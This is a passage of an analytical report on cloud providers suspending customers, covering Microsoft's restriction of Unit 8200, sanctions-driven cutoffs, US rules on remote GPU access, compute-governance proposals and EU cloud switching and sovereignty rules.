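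**Investors.** In July 2025, 60 shareholders asked Microsoft to review how it oversees customers who misuse AI. They held $80 million of shares in a company then worth over $3 trillion, so they could attract attention but had far too few votes to outvote other shareholders.

Press coverage fits the timing better than any other explanation. Microsoft opened its second review nine days after the August article and attributed the decision to it. But press and staff pressure were connected, because the article relied on people inside Microsoft and on internal company documents.

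The recordings were stored in the Netherlands and Ireland, where EU privacy law applies. The maximum fine is 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $11 billion of Microsoft's $281.7 billion. In 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, less than 0.1 percent of its revenue over that period. On those numbers, even a small chance of a large fine would outweigh the income from the partnership.

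Fear of fines probably explains what Microsoft did in 2026 better than it explains the September decision. The Irish complaint came more than two months after the cutoff. In May 2026, Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* described Microsoft's leadership as apparently afraid that other Israeli bodies were also breaking its terms, exposing the company to lawsuits and European fines. But Microsoft's lawyers probably knew before the complaint that the data was in Europe, so the risk of fines may have influenced the September decision too.

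Smith justified the restriction by writing that for more than two decades Microsoft had refused, in every country, to provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft may well be sincere about this principle, but it did not stop the unit from using Azure for more than three years. Ignoring the principle began to harm the company only once the story was public.

### Did it matter?

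The Guardian called the restriction the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began. The day after the announcement, Amnesty International (2025) welcomed it as a "strong signal" to other companies and asked Microsoft to examine all its Israeli contracts. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) treats it as an important first step.

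In May 2026, EFF developed the argument that Microsoft had set a precedent. Cloud providers often claim that they only supply a service and that customers decide how to use it. EFF argued that Microsoft had shown otherwise by investigating and suspending services, so Google and Amazon could no longer pretend that they were unable to act. EFF is right, but the precedent does little to restrain the Israeli military while its other two large suppliers decline to follow it. EFF found that neither had been as responsive as Microsoft, and Amazon had not even acknowledged the letter EFF sent the previous autumn.

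In *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, Berger (2025) makes the more ambitious claim that private firms can now hold a "kill switch" over state surveillance. He thinks this matters because courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and an intelligence agency that has just failed to prevent an attack has a strong incentive to collect more data. A supplier may then be the only outsider able to say no. Berger also worries about this power. He asks where a company should draw the line, since an army can also use Word and Excel for surveillance, and he thinks agencies may respond by avoiding private clouds, particularly foreign ones.

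The surveillance seems to have survived Microsoft's restriction, so "kill switch" is a questionable description. Berger himself quotes Israeli officials who said the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data before losing access. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army. An army would say this even if it had been harmed, but the claim is believable for the stored recordings because the unit had seven weeks to prepare and could turn to a very large rival provider.

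The effect of losing the AI services is less certain. Microsoft has not said which ones it disabled, and nobody has reported how soon the unit replaced them. If its analysts relied on Azure to transcribe or translate calls, they may have worked more slowly for a while. The most useful evidence would be data on how many calls the unit collected in autumn 2025 and how long it took to process them, but only Israeli intelligence has that data.

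Hossam Nasr, an organiser of No Azure for Apartheid and a former Microsoft employee, called the announcement a "significant and unprecedented win". But he pointed out that Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services to only one unit", leaving most of its contract with the Israeli military intact.

Nasr's second point is stronger, because the scope of the cutoff limited what it could achieve. Storage is among the easiest cloud products to replace. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have cost the unit considerably less than using Azure. The ministry's Office and Windows licences would have been much harder to give up, as many Russian organisations had found with Western business software. Threatening to withdraw them might have given Microsoft some leverage over the surveillance itself. Microsoft never publicly made such a threat. It asked only that the ministry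 stop using Microsoft's services for mass surveillance of civilians, so the unit could comply by moving the recordings to Amazon.

### Microsoft's business in Israel since then

The inquiry had more known effect on Microsoft's Israeli branch than on Unit 8200. In early May 2026 Microsoft announced, without giving a reason, that Alon Haimovich, who had run its Israeli sales office for four years, would leave at the end of the month. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that a team from headquarters had visited several weeks earlier to examine the office's dealings with the defence ministry. It also reported that investigators suspected the local management of not being open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the branch's governance department left too.

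Both Globes and Ynetnews connect the departures to the inquiry, though Microsoft declined to comment and did not mention the departures in its June summary. Globes reported that Microsoft France would run the Israeli office for the time being, but company sources told Ynetnews that this was wrong. In August Microsoft appointed Nati Amsterdam, previously the head of Nvidia's Israeli business.

Meanwhile the ministry was moving its work to other providers. In May Globes cited estimates that defence computing units had recently moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft with little more than office software and other simple programs. If the estimates are right, Microsoft's decision about one unit lost it business with many others.

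Microsoft would have lost some of that business anyway. Amazon and Google won Nimbus, the Israeli government's large cloud contract, in 2021, on terms that reportedly make it hard for them to cancel. Ministries had been under pressure to switch since then. In 2026 the Finance Ministry decided to replace Microsoft Office with Google's equivalent, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026). The defence ministry had been slower to switch than others, and the cutoff gave it a new reason to move faster.

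The restriction also did not end criticism of Microsoft. On 1 July 2026, nine months after the restriction and four weeks after the inquiry closed, the Israeli news site ynet reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to use their power.

Microsoft's contract with the defence ministry comes up for renewal at the end of 2026. In May, Globes reported that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. As of early December, there was still no public news of a new agreement.

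## Who decides on a cutoff, the company or its home government?

No government is known to have told Microsoft to restrict Unit 8200. The year before, though, an EU law had left the company little choice but to disconnect Russian customers from its business software. Most other cutoffs fall between these two cases. The table lists the cases in order, starting with those where the company had the most choice.

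| Case | Who started it | Did the law require it? | What the company could decide | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, 2021 | Amazon, after complaints and public pressure | No | Everything | Amazon |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft, after press reports | No | Everything | Microsoft |
| Railway, 2026 | An automated check at Google, by Railway's account | No | Everything, though perhaps no person decided | Google |
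| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Amazon, after a senator's staff asked about the site | No | Everything, on paper | Amazon |
| New Russian customers, 2022 | The companies, under pressure from Ukraine and investors | Mostly not | Whether to withdraw, and how far | The companies |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | The EU, by listing it | Disputed | Whether to suspend before asking the EU | Microsoft |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | The US, by listing it | Yes, but only after 30 days | When to stop, and what to do with the records | The US; a Dutch court for the records |
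| Karim Khan's email, 2025 | The US, by sanctioning him | Probably | How narrowly to act | The US |
| Russian business software, 2024 | The EU, by banning its supply | Yes | In practice, the exact date | The EU |

Companies kept some discretion even in the cases at the bottom of the table. Microsoft began disconnecting its Russian customers on 16 May 2024, eight weeks after the EU's deadline of 20 March. AWS agreed to release Amsterdam Trade Bank's data to the trustees, but Microsoft refused until a judge ordered it to, although both companies faced the same US sanctions listing.

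The last column matters most to the customer. A company that acted on its own could restore service whenever it liked, as Google did with Railway's account after about twenty minutes. When the cutoff was compelled, the customer needed a government to reverse its decision or grant a licence. Courts helped only in limited ways, as when the Amsterdam judge made Microsoft give access to the bank's files.

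Sometimes the government behind a cutoff was not the provider's own. Microsoft is American, but it ended its Russian subscriptions because of European law, which also prompted it to suspend Nayara in India. A provider with subsidiaries and data centres in many countries must obey several governments.

### How a government makes a provider act

American sanctions mostly rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president broad control over dealings with foreign persons during a declared national emergency. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes regulating AI through the owners of data centres, notes that critics could call a permanent state of emergency government overreach. The law is also little use against a purely American customer, so a president who wanted Parler offline could not simply have put it on a sanctions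 list.

The American government has weaker tools for dealing with domestic customers. The Defense Production Act lets it demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base. Heim and colleagues thought this power was not enough to support continuous reporting, and they found no clear way for the government to check the companies' answers.

A government can also target the hardware a service runs on or a type of product, as the EU did with business software. Or it can apply informal pressure, as Senator Lieberman's staff may have done when they asked Amazon about WikiLeaks.

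### Renting chips that a customer may not buy

Export controls have recently become the most important of these tools for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. But BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. So a Chinese company that could not buy these chips could rent them in a third country.

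A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and that it would stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence to export advanced chips anywhere if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

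"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A cluster that size is large for a university, but a leading AI developer may use tens of thousands of chips to train a single model. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites if it runs them as one system.

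The rule therefore controls the rental by controlling the chip. It also covers chips that a data centre already has, if the operator starts using them for such customers. Operators that were already serving them above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". If a data centre in Malaysia rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company and BIS refuses the licence, the operator can cut off its customer, shrink the service below the limit, or risk losing its supply of American chips. Most would probably give up the customer, since a data centre that can't buy new accelerators will soon fall behind its competitors.

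The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many deliveries to companies with American headquarters if the seller reports them. The exemption gives American hyperscalers an advantage over local providers in those countries and keeps more of the world's accelerators with companies that Washington can easily direct.

The rule is aimed at foreign data centres, and it still seems to leave a Chinese company free to rent machines inside the United States, because installing a chip in Virginia is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate and license remote access itself, and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it then needed action from the Senate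 Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) appeared, and there is no sign that it has become law since. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill that two House members introduced in June 2026, would encourage providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

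### Checking who the customer is

These rules work only if the provider knows who is renting its machines. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any that trained a very large AI model. Critics objected that this would do little against hackers, invade customers' privacy and send business to foreign competitors. The requirement to report on AI training came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Commerce Department had not finished the rule by then, and the rule's status since is unclear.

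BIS has instead made identity checks a condition of buying chips. Its January 2026 rule on licences to sell certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires buyers to screen their own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. The pre-publication text in the Federal Register also requires applicants to list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or who have an ultimate parent company there.

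The November rule has a similar effect without a separate identity law. An operator can't know whether its data centre is above the limit until it finds out who ultimately owns its customers. That can be difficult, because a company in Singapore may have a parent in the Cayman Islands and an owner in Shenzhen. Some operators may decide it is safer to turn away any customer whose ownership is unclear. Small European providers have already shown similar over-compliance in their dealings with the International Criminal Court.

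### States and the companies at the hubs

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that governments can use private companies in this way because global networks tend to become concentrated. Newcomers usually join the network that most others already use, and businesses build central hubs to save money, so in time most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can then use it against other countries.

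Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that banks use to send each other payment instructions. Its founders created it partly to avoid depending on a system owned by a single American bank, and it carried its first message in 1977. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and a bank without access had great difficulty moving money abroad.

Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can exploit a hub. It can gather information from what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates a guard can watch at any time. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the government needs physical or legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. European countries, for instance, host important internet companies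 and exchanges, but their privacy laws limit how much information their governments can collect from them.

The cloud fits the theory less neatly than SWIFT does. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks are on it, while a hospital gains little from other hospitals being on Azure and could buy much the same service from Google. Farrell and Newman accept that their argument doesn't apply to goods that many suppliers sell and that need no shared network. Any one cloud provider is therefore a weak chokepoint. But the three largest are all under American law, so together they make a strong one. Unit 8200 could apparently take its recordings from Microsoft to Amazon. A company on the American sanctions list can't legally buy from Microsoft, Amazon or Google without a licence. (Parler ended up in a similar position without any listing, because other hosts made the same choice as Amazon.)

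The American government can now cut foreign customers off from cloud services. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought that it could watch other states through internet communications but had no domestic institutions for cutting them off. In October 2026 it sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself, which had long relied on American software, and in November it restricted how much computing power foreign data centres may rent to Chinese companies. The sanctions on the court relied on powers that were decades old, but organisations had come to do more of their work on American companies' machines or software.

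The panopticon effect is easier to overlook, because the customer keeps its service. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the American government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to between 42,000 and 43,996 accounts. The 2018 CLOUD Act also helps it obtain data that American providers store abroad. Cutting a customer off weakens this effect, because the customer stops putting new data where the government can demand it, and other customers who see this may leave too. An intelligence agency may therefore prefer that a hostile customer keep its account.

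In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a later Foreign Affairs cover story, Farrell adds that the United States must now defend itself against other powers that have their own chokepoints. Nayara's suspension, which began with an EU listing, is a small example.

### Cloud providers as regulators' assistants

Heim and colleagues also see data centres as hubs, but they want governments to use them to make AI safer. They argue that only a few companies can supply enough computing power to train or run the most advanced models, so a regulator that works through those companies can reach every important AI developer. Governments already use airlines and banks this way. Airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks must keep records and act on suspicious payments.

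They give cloud providers four functions:

| Function | What the provider would do | How feasible it looked in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Good enough against opportunists, but not against well-funded experts |
| Record keeper | Keep records of who used how much computing power | Providers already do it |
| Verifier | Check who the customer is, what kind of work it is running and how much | Likely for identity and scale, but not for details such as the training data |
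| Enforcer | Limit or stop the service of a customer that breaks the rules | Easy for a whole account, but not yet possible for a single model |

Much of the checking would need only information that providers already collect for billing. The basic estimate of how much computing a customer has used is:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak used × time

Suppose a customer rents 40,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 34 percent of their peak for 90 days. That comes to about 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ at which Biden's order required a report. Power use and the traffic between machines can help show whether the customer is training a model or running one. A customer could disguise these patterns, but Heim and colleagues expect that this would often be too expensive because it would waste so much computing power.

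A developer could also split the work among several providers so that none of them sees enough to report. Heim and colleagues answer that each new generation of models needs roughly ten times as much computing as the last, so if a government sets the threshold just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay under it. This argument is fairly convincing for the biggest projects, because few providers are that large. It becomes less convincing as better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge.

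The paper acknowledges other limits. Many AI developers run their own data centres or have close financial ties to their provider, and a company has little reason to report itself. This problem has grown since 2024, because SpaceX now both develops models and sells cloud services. Customers might also move to countries with looser rules. More regulation could strengthen the hyperscalers by making it harder for small providers to compete, and governments could misuse the information they get. In 2024 the American government had no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later do harm, and its emergency powers did not cover domestic developers. The paper therefore calls for new laws, including a process for appeals. Such a process would have helped SSLMate, which never found out why Google had suspended it.

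Another limit, also seen in the Unit 8200 case, is that a provider can't tell what a customer's work is for if it doesn't read the customer's files. It could enforce a rule against training very large models without a licence, but not one against training a model for mass surveillance, unless somebody told it what the customer was doing.

The American government has since adopted part of the method for a different purpose. Under the November rule, data centres must find out who owns their customers, add up how much computing power they use and withdraw service above a limit. Heim and colleagues had also suggested that governments sell advanced chips only to countries that join a common system of oversight, and the rule sets a similar condition for individual data centres. But it sorts customers by nationality, so a careful Chinese developer faces a limit that a reckless American one does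 not.

### Is the companies' power only borrowed?

On one view, providers have no real power of their own and only pass on the power of governments. Farrell and Newman lean this way, since in their theory states coerce and companies supply the means. Drezner's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) defines the term more broadly, to cover any "actor", which would include Amazon, that exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

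The Parler and Unit 8200 cutoffs are hard to explain as uses of the home government's power. No official is known to have asked for either one, and neither obviously suited the government of the day. Donald Trump was still president when Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a network that many of his supporters hoped he would join. The United States was Israel's closest ally when Microsoft restricted Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. Both companies relied on contracts that American courts would uphold, but if that makes their power the government's, the same is true of a landlord who evicts a tenant, and the claim is no longer specific to cloud providers.

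When a company does more than the law requires, it is harder to tell who made the decision. Microsoft cut off Amsterdam Trade Bank weeks before it had to, and ProcoliX refused new contracts with the International Criminal Court in September 2026, the month before Washington sanctioned the court itself. Both acted out of fear of the American government, so the government influenced decisions it hadn't ordered, but the companies still decided how much harm the customer suffered.

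Cases in which a company's interests conflict with its government's demands best show who decides. Microsoft had a good commercial reason to keep Karim Khan's email running, because European governments were watching to see whether they could rely on the company, but Khan lost his account anyway. Microsoft's lawyers later found an argument for leaving such accounts alone, so the company may resist next time, but it looked for that argument only after seeing how badly Europeans reacted.

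Companies have also freely chosen to take their government's side. Heim and colleagues recall that in 2017 Microsoft proposed that technology companies become a "Digital Switzerland", neutral in any cyberattack. Five years later it was helping to defend Ukraine's government networks against Russia. This is evidence, as Heim and colleagues argue, that technology companies are increasingly willing to play a part in geopolitics, but Microsoft took the side that Washington already supported.

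If providers had power comparable to a state's, one might expect at least one of them to have used it against its own government. There seems to be no clear case of a cloud provider doing so in the middle of a contract. Google came closest in 2018. After protests by its staff, it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Letting a contract run out is a form of cutoff, so this is a partial exception. But Google gave months of notice, the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, and Google later went back to competing for military cloud work. (The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned an AI developer's terms of use.)

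Outside the cloud, Elon Musk came closer to an abrupt cutoff. During a public quarrel with Trump in June 2025, he announced that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the spacecraft NASA relied on to take its astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. The threat was strong in that NASA had no good replacement for Dragon. But Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, and SpaceX needed official licences to launch.

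The lack of a clear case of a provider cutting off its home government is only moderate evidence that providers could not do so. Governments pay well and seldom embarrass a provider enough to outweigh the profit, so providers may rarely have wanted to cut one off. But the American government could respond in ways that Parler and Unit 8200 could not, by cancelling its other contracts with the company, investigating it or asking Congress to forbid the cutoff.

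## Can a customer protect itself against a cutoff?

Israel's government seems to have protected itself by contract. In 2021 it hired Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal that supplies cloud computing and AI to its ministries and army. According to leaked documents that the Guardian reported on in October 2025, neither company may suspend Israel's access, even if Israel breaks the company's terms of service. Parler's contract, by contrast, allowed AWS to suspend it immediately over a breach.

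### The Nimbus terms

The documents reportedly also require the companies to send Israel payments in coded amounts to alert it when they secretly hand its data to a foreign authority. Both companies deny wrongdoing, according to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*. Google called the accusations false, pointed out that a request for proposals is not a final contract, and said the idea that it would evade its legal obligations in any country was "categorically wrong". Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality duties under binding orders.

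These answers mostly concern the coded payments. Amazon's statement doesn't mention the ban on suspension. A company could promise never to suspend a customer and still truthfully deny evading the law, because such a promise is not illegal in itself. Google's point about tender documents would matter if the final contract dropped the ban, but Google has not published the contract.

Google also says that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the deal. The Intercept (2024) reviewed contract documents and an internal email showing that the deal instead follows an "adjusted" policy that Google and the Israeli government drafted together. It is unclear how the two policies differ. EFF cites reports that Israel is allowed to use anything in Google's cloud catalogue for any purpose. If so, Israel could hardly breach the policy. Google would also have trouble noticing a breach. The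 Intercept (2025) reported on an internal document in which Google acknowledged that it could not oversee how Israel used its tools.

Israel could get such terms because it wrote the conditions of the tender and several large companies were competing for the contract. Microsoft's bid failed partly because it refused some of the conditions, according to Engadget, citing the Guardian. A small firm like SSLMate accepts a standard agreement on a web page. If SSLMate asked Google for a ban on suspension, Google would lose almost nothing by refusing.

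Providers also have a decent reason to refuse. They have huge numbers of small customers they barely know, some of whom mine cryptocurrency with stolen credit cards or attack other people's computers. A provider that could not suspend such customers quickly would put others at risk. By contrast, it knows who a customer like the Israeli government is. A customer of Railway's size falls in between, and could reasonably ask for a named contact and a phone call before any suspension.

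Even the Nimbus terms offer little protection against a foreign order. If the United States put an Israeli agency on its sanctions list, Google and Amazon would have to comply with the sanctions despite their promises, and the agency could at best claim damages afterwards. The terms mainly protect Israel from the companies' own managers, staff and shareholders. That protection is still valuable, since pressure from staff and shareholders contributed to Microsoft's decision to restrict Unit 8200, which reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon.

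### How long the data takes to move

A customer without such a contract needs to be able to leave quickly. The minimum time for copying its data out is simple to work out:

time = amount of data in bits ÷ speed of the connection in bits per second

Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Copying that much would take about 107 days at 10 gigabits a second, a fast connection for a business, and about 11 days at 100 gigabits a second. Parler had a little over a day before its cutoff, and copying 11,500 terabytes in one day would require more than 1,000 gigabits a second.

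Unit 8200 reportedly moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days. Moving that much in a week requires a continuous transfer rate of about 106 gigabits a second. That rate makes the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' allegation that Microsoft greatly raised the ministry's transfer limits more plausible, because moving the recordings out of the Netherlands would probably have taken much longer under an ordinary limit.

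Few customers have nearly that much data. The 44 terabytes that AWS agreed to release to Amsterdam Trade Bank's trustees would take about ten hours to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. Real transfers are slower, because millions of small files take longer to copy than a few big ones and the receiving disks can limit the speed. But an ordinary company with a day's notice and a working login can usually copy its data.

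### What is harder to move than data

The programs that use a customer's data are harder to move than the data itself. Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a database that only its cloud provider sells. It can export the orders as a file in an afternoon. But its programs send requests in a form that only that database accepts, and they may rely on the provider to start another program whenever an order arrives. If the shop changes providers, it has to rewrite and test those parts before it can take orders again. If it had used an open-source database, it could run the same one with any provider. Parler's former chief executive blamed part of the company's five-week outage on this kind of dependence on Amazon's engineering.

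Staff skills don't transfer well either. Engineers who have spent ten years on Azure know how it fails and what it charges for. They would be close to beginners at AWS and would have to learn it during an emergency.

An organisation can easily forget its identity system, which holds the list of its staff, checks their passwords and controls what each of them can open. Many organisations use one system for nearly everything, including programs from other suppliers. If a provider suspends it, staff can't log in to services still running elsewhere, perhaps including the backup. Every organisation should keep at least one emergency login that does not depend on its main provider.

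Microsoft officials know how difficult and expensive it is for customers to leave its cloud, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm that follows the company.

### What each remedy protects against

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service set up so that a foreign government or foreign parent company cannot easily switch it off or read its data. It is one of several remedies that protect against different threats.

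| Remedy | Company decision | Foreign order | Outage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several providers at once | Good, unless they all object to the customer | Good only if one is beyond that government's reach | Good, if each part can run alone | Duplicate machines and engineering |
| Backup with another company | Saves the data, not the service | Same, if that company may still deal with the customer | Saves the data, not the service | Storage, and practice at restoring |
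| Open-source software | Makes moving quicker | Its developer can't switch it off | Little help | People to maintain it |
| Owned hardware | Good | Good for machines already bought | The customer has to fix its own | Machines, buildings and staff |
| Sovereign cloud | Little better than any other cloud | Depends on the owner and on who writes the software | Little better than any other cloud | Often a higher price and fewer services |

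A customer can spread its work across several providers, which the industry calls multi-cloud. This helps only if each part can run without the others. Railway used Google, AWS and its own machines, yet losing Google alone made every program on its platform unreachable. To keep the parts independent, engineers have to use only features that all the providers offer, or build things separately for each one. Using both AWS and Microsoft doesn't protect a customer against an American government order, because both companies are subject to American law.

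Keeping two clouds in sync also means constantly sending data between them, and providers have traditionally charged for this. These fees are falling in Europe. Google offers such transfers free, Computer Weekly reported, while Microsoft provides them at cost. According to TechRound, AWS says most of its customers pay nothing because the first 100 gigabytes each month are free. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry that much in 80 seconds, so a large customer would soon have to pay.

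A backup with another company is the cheapest remedy and probably the best value. It needs a separate account and login, and somebody has to practise restoring from it, since a restoration that takes three weeks may be too late. An organisation that fears sanctions should choose a backup company outside the sanctioning government's reach, though even a Dutch firm may turn it down, as ProcoliX did when it refused new contracts with the International Criminal Court.

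Open-source software protects a customer only against a cutoff by its software supplier. No supplier can withdraw openDesk from the court, but the software still needs machines to run on, and whoever owns those machines can switch them off.

A customer that owns its hardware has no cloud provider to cut it off. Owning can also be cheaper for steady work such as storage, as one of +972 Magazine's sources claimed about Unit 8200. It is much less attractive for work that comes in bursts, because the customer has to buy enough machines for its busiest day and leave many of them idle on other days. The customer also still depends on other companies for internet access, software updates and new chips.

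Which of these protections is worth paying for depends on what is most likely to get the customer cut off. A start-up is far more likely to lose its account to an automated fraud check than to a sanctions order, so it needs little more than a backup elsewhere. Few firms could justify the cost of running a full second copy of their service, but a bank with Russian owners or a court that indicts heads of government might, because sanctions are a more realistic threat to them.

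### Europe's switching rules

The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers a legal right to leave, and its switching rules have applied since September 2025. They also bind providers outside the EU that serve customers inside it, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* points out. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of its laws, sets out the steps:

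1. The customer gives notice, which the contract may not set at more than two months.
2. The provider then has 30 days to help it move, and must keep the service running meanwhile. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider has 14 working days to explain why and may take up to seven months. The customer can extend the period once.
3. For at least another 30 days, the customer can still retrieve its data.

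From 12 January 2027 providers may no longer charge for switching. Until then they may charge no more than the switch costs them. (For customers who use two clouds in parallel, providers may go on passing on the cost of transfers.)

The law imposes the strictest duties on providers of raw machines, so it helps most with the products that were already easiest to replace. These providers must take all reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent results from its new supplier. Providers of other services must offer open interfaces and, where no common standard exists, export the data in a usable format. They don't have to hand over trade secrets or develop new technology. Providers must also tell customers which services are very costly to leave, or impossible to leave without serious disruption.

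The bigger limitation is that these rights are for customers who choose to leave. The switching rules do not require a provider to give any minimum notice before it suspends an account, so they would not have given Parler more time. But before a cutoff, a customer can use them to find out what it could export and what it would have to rebuild, and to leave a provider it no longer trusts.

Lawyers still disagree about how strong the right is. In July 2026 the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that nobody had clarified whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand its data. The EU is also revising the Data Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Taylor Wessing, the proposal would exempt smaller providers from most of the switching duties, along with custom-made services under contracts from before 12 September 2025. Raw infrastructure would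 stay fully covered. National governments agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the European Parliament is not expected to settle its own until February 2027 (KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026)).

### Microsoft's promise to Europe

On 30 April 2025 Microsoft promised to "promptly and vigorously contest" an order from any government to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, going to court if necessary. It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, making it binding on the parent company and every subsidiary. It also said a board made up entirely of European nationals would oversee its European data centres.

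Microsoft also planned for European partners to take over if a court made it suspend service. Microsoft would keep copies of its code in a secure store in Switzerland and give those partners the legal right to use it. Fortune quotes Brad Smith promising such arrangements "if we ever find ourselves losing".

The promise covers only contracts with governments, so a bank like Amsterdam Trade Bank would not get the clause. It also concerns orders to suspend "cloud operations in Europe", but the orders that have caused trouble were sanctions on particular customers. News that Karim Khan had lost his Microsoft email came the month after the promise, and there is no sign that Microsoft went to court over it. Another sanctions listing like his is quite likely, and it is unclear whether the promise would apply. A general shutdown of cloud services in Europe is very unlikely, because it would cost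 American companies enormous revenue.

The flyingpenguin blog post *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers* objects that the pledge does nothing about American warrants for data. That is true, but Microsoft has separately pledged to challenge demands for European business and government data wherever it has legal grounds, and to pay compensation if it discloses data in breach of EU law. Encrypting files and keeping the keys also protects customers from such warrants, but not from a cutoff, because they can't reach files on a suspended account, encrypted or not.

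### Can an American-owned sovereign cloud refuse an American order?

A customer probably can't protect itself for long. If Washington ordered Microsoft to stop serving a European ministry, the order would bind the parent company in the United States, whose managers could go to prison for ignoring it. They could sue, but they would have to comply in the meantime unless a judge blocked the order. If Europeans sat on the board of Microsoft's subsidiary, they might refuse to pass the instruction on, which would at least cause a delay. But the parent owns the subsidiary and could presumably replace the board. In any case, Microsoft's engineers in America would have to stop helping.

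Two other services put European companies in charge. Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Capgemini and Orange, offers Azure and Microsoft's office software under French control. In Germany, SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud is building a similar service for the public sector, with German staff in German data centres. An American order to Microsoft could stop the updates but would not switch off their machines. Without updates, Bleu would be in roughly the position of SAP's Russian customers after SAP ended support.

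The code in Switzerland is meant to help with this. Whether it would help depends on how quickly French or German engineers could learn to maintain an enormous body of software that other people wrote, and nobody seems to have tried this in public. Even six months of maintenance would be far better than the eight days Microsoft gave Amsterdam Trade Bank, and a ministry could use the time to move its most important systems. It matters a lot whether the partner already has the code and the right to use it, because handing them over after the order might itself break American law.

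### The EU's proposed sovereignty levels

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which would sort cloud services for the public sector by how well they resist foreign control. The criteria are in an annex.

| Level | Who may own the provider | Main protection against a foreign government |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone, if the provider is established in the EU | Machines and data stay in the EU, but there is no test of resistance to a shutdown order |
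| 2 | Anyone, on the same condition | A foreign-owned provider must show that its owner can't disrupt the service or make it apply foreign sanctions |
| 3 | EU owners, or owners from countries the Commission has approved | Staff must also be EU citizens |
| 4 | EU owners only | No foreign company may control the software either |

Level 2 directly addresses what happened to Amsterdam Trade Bank and Karim Khan. To meet it, a provider would have to prove that its parent's control can't oblige it to apply American sanctions, unless EU or national law accepts them. An American parent is legally bound to apply those sanctions, so it is hard to see how an American-owned provider could honestly meet Level 2.

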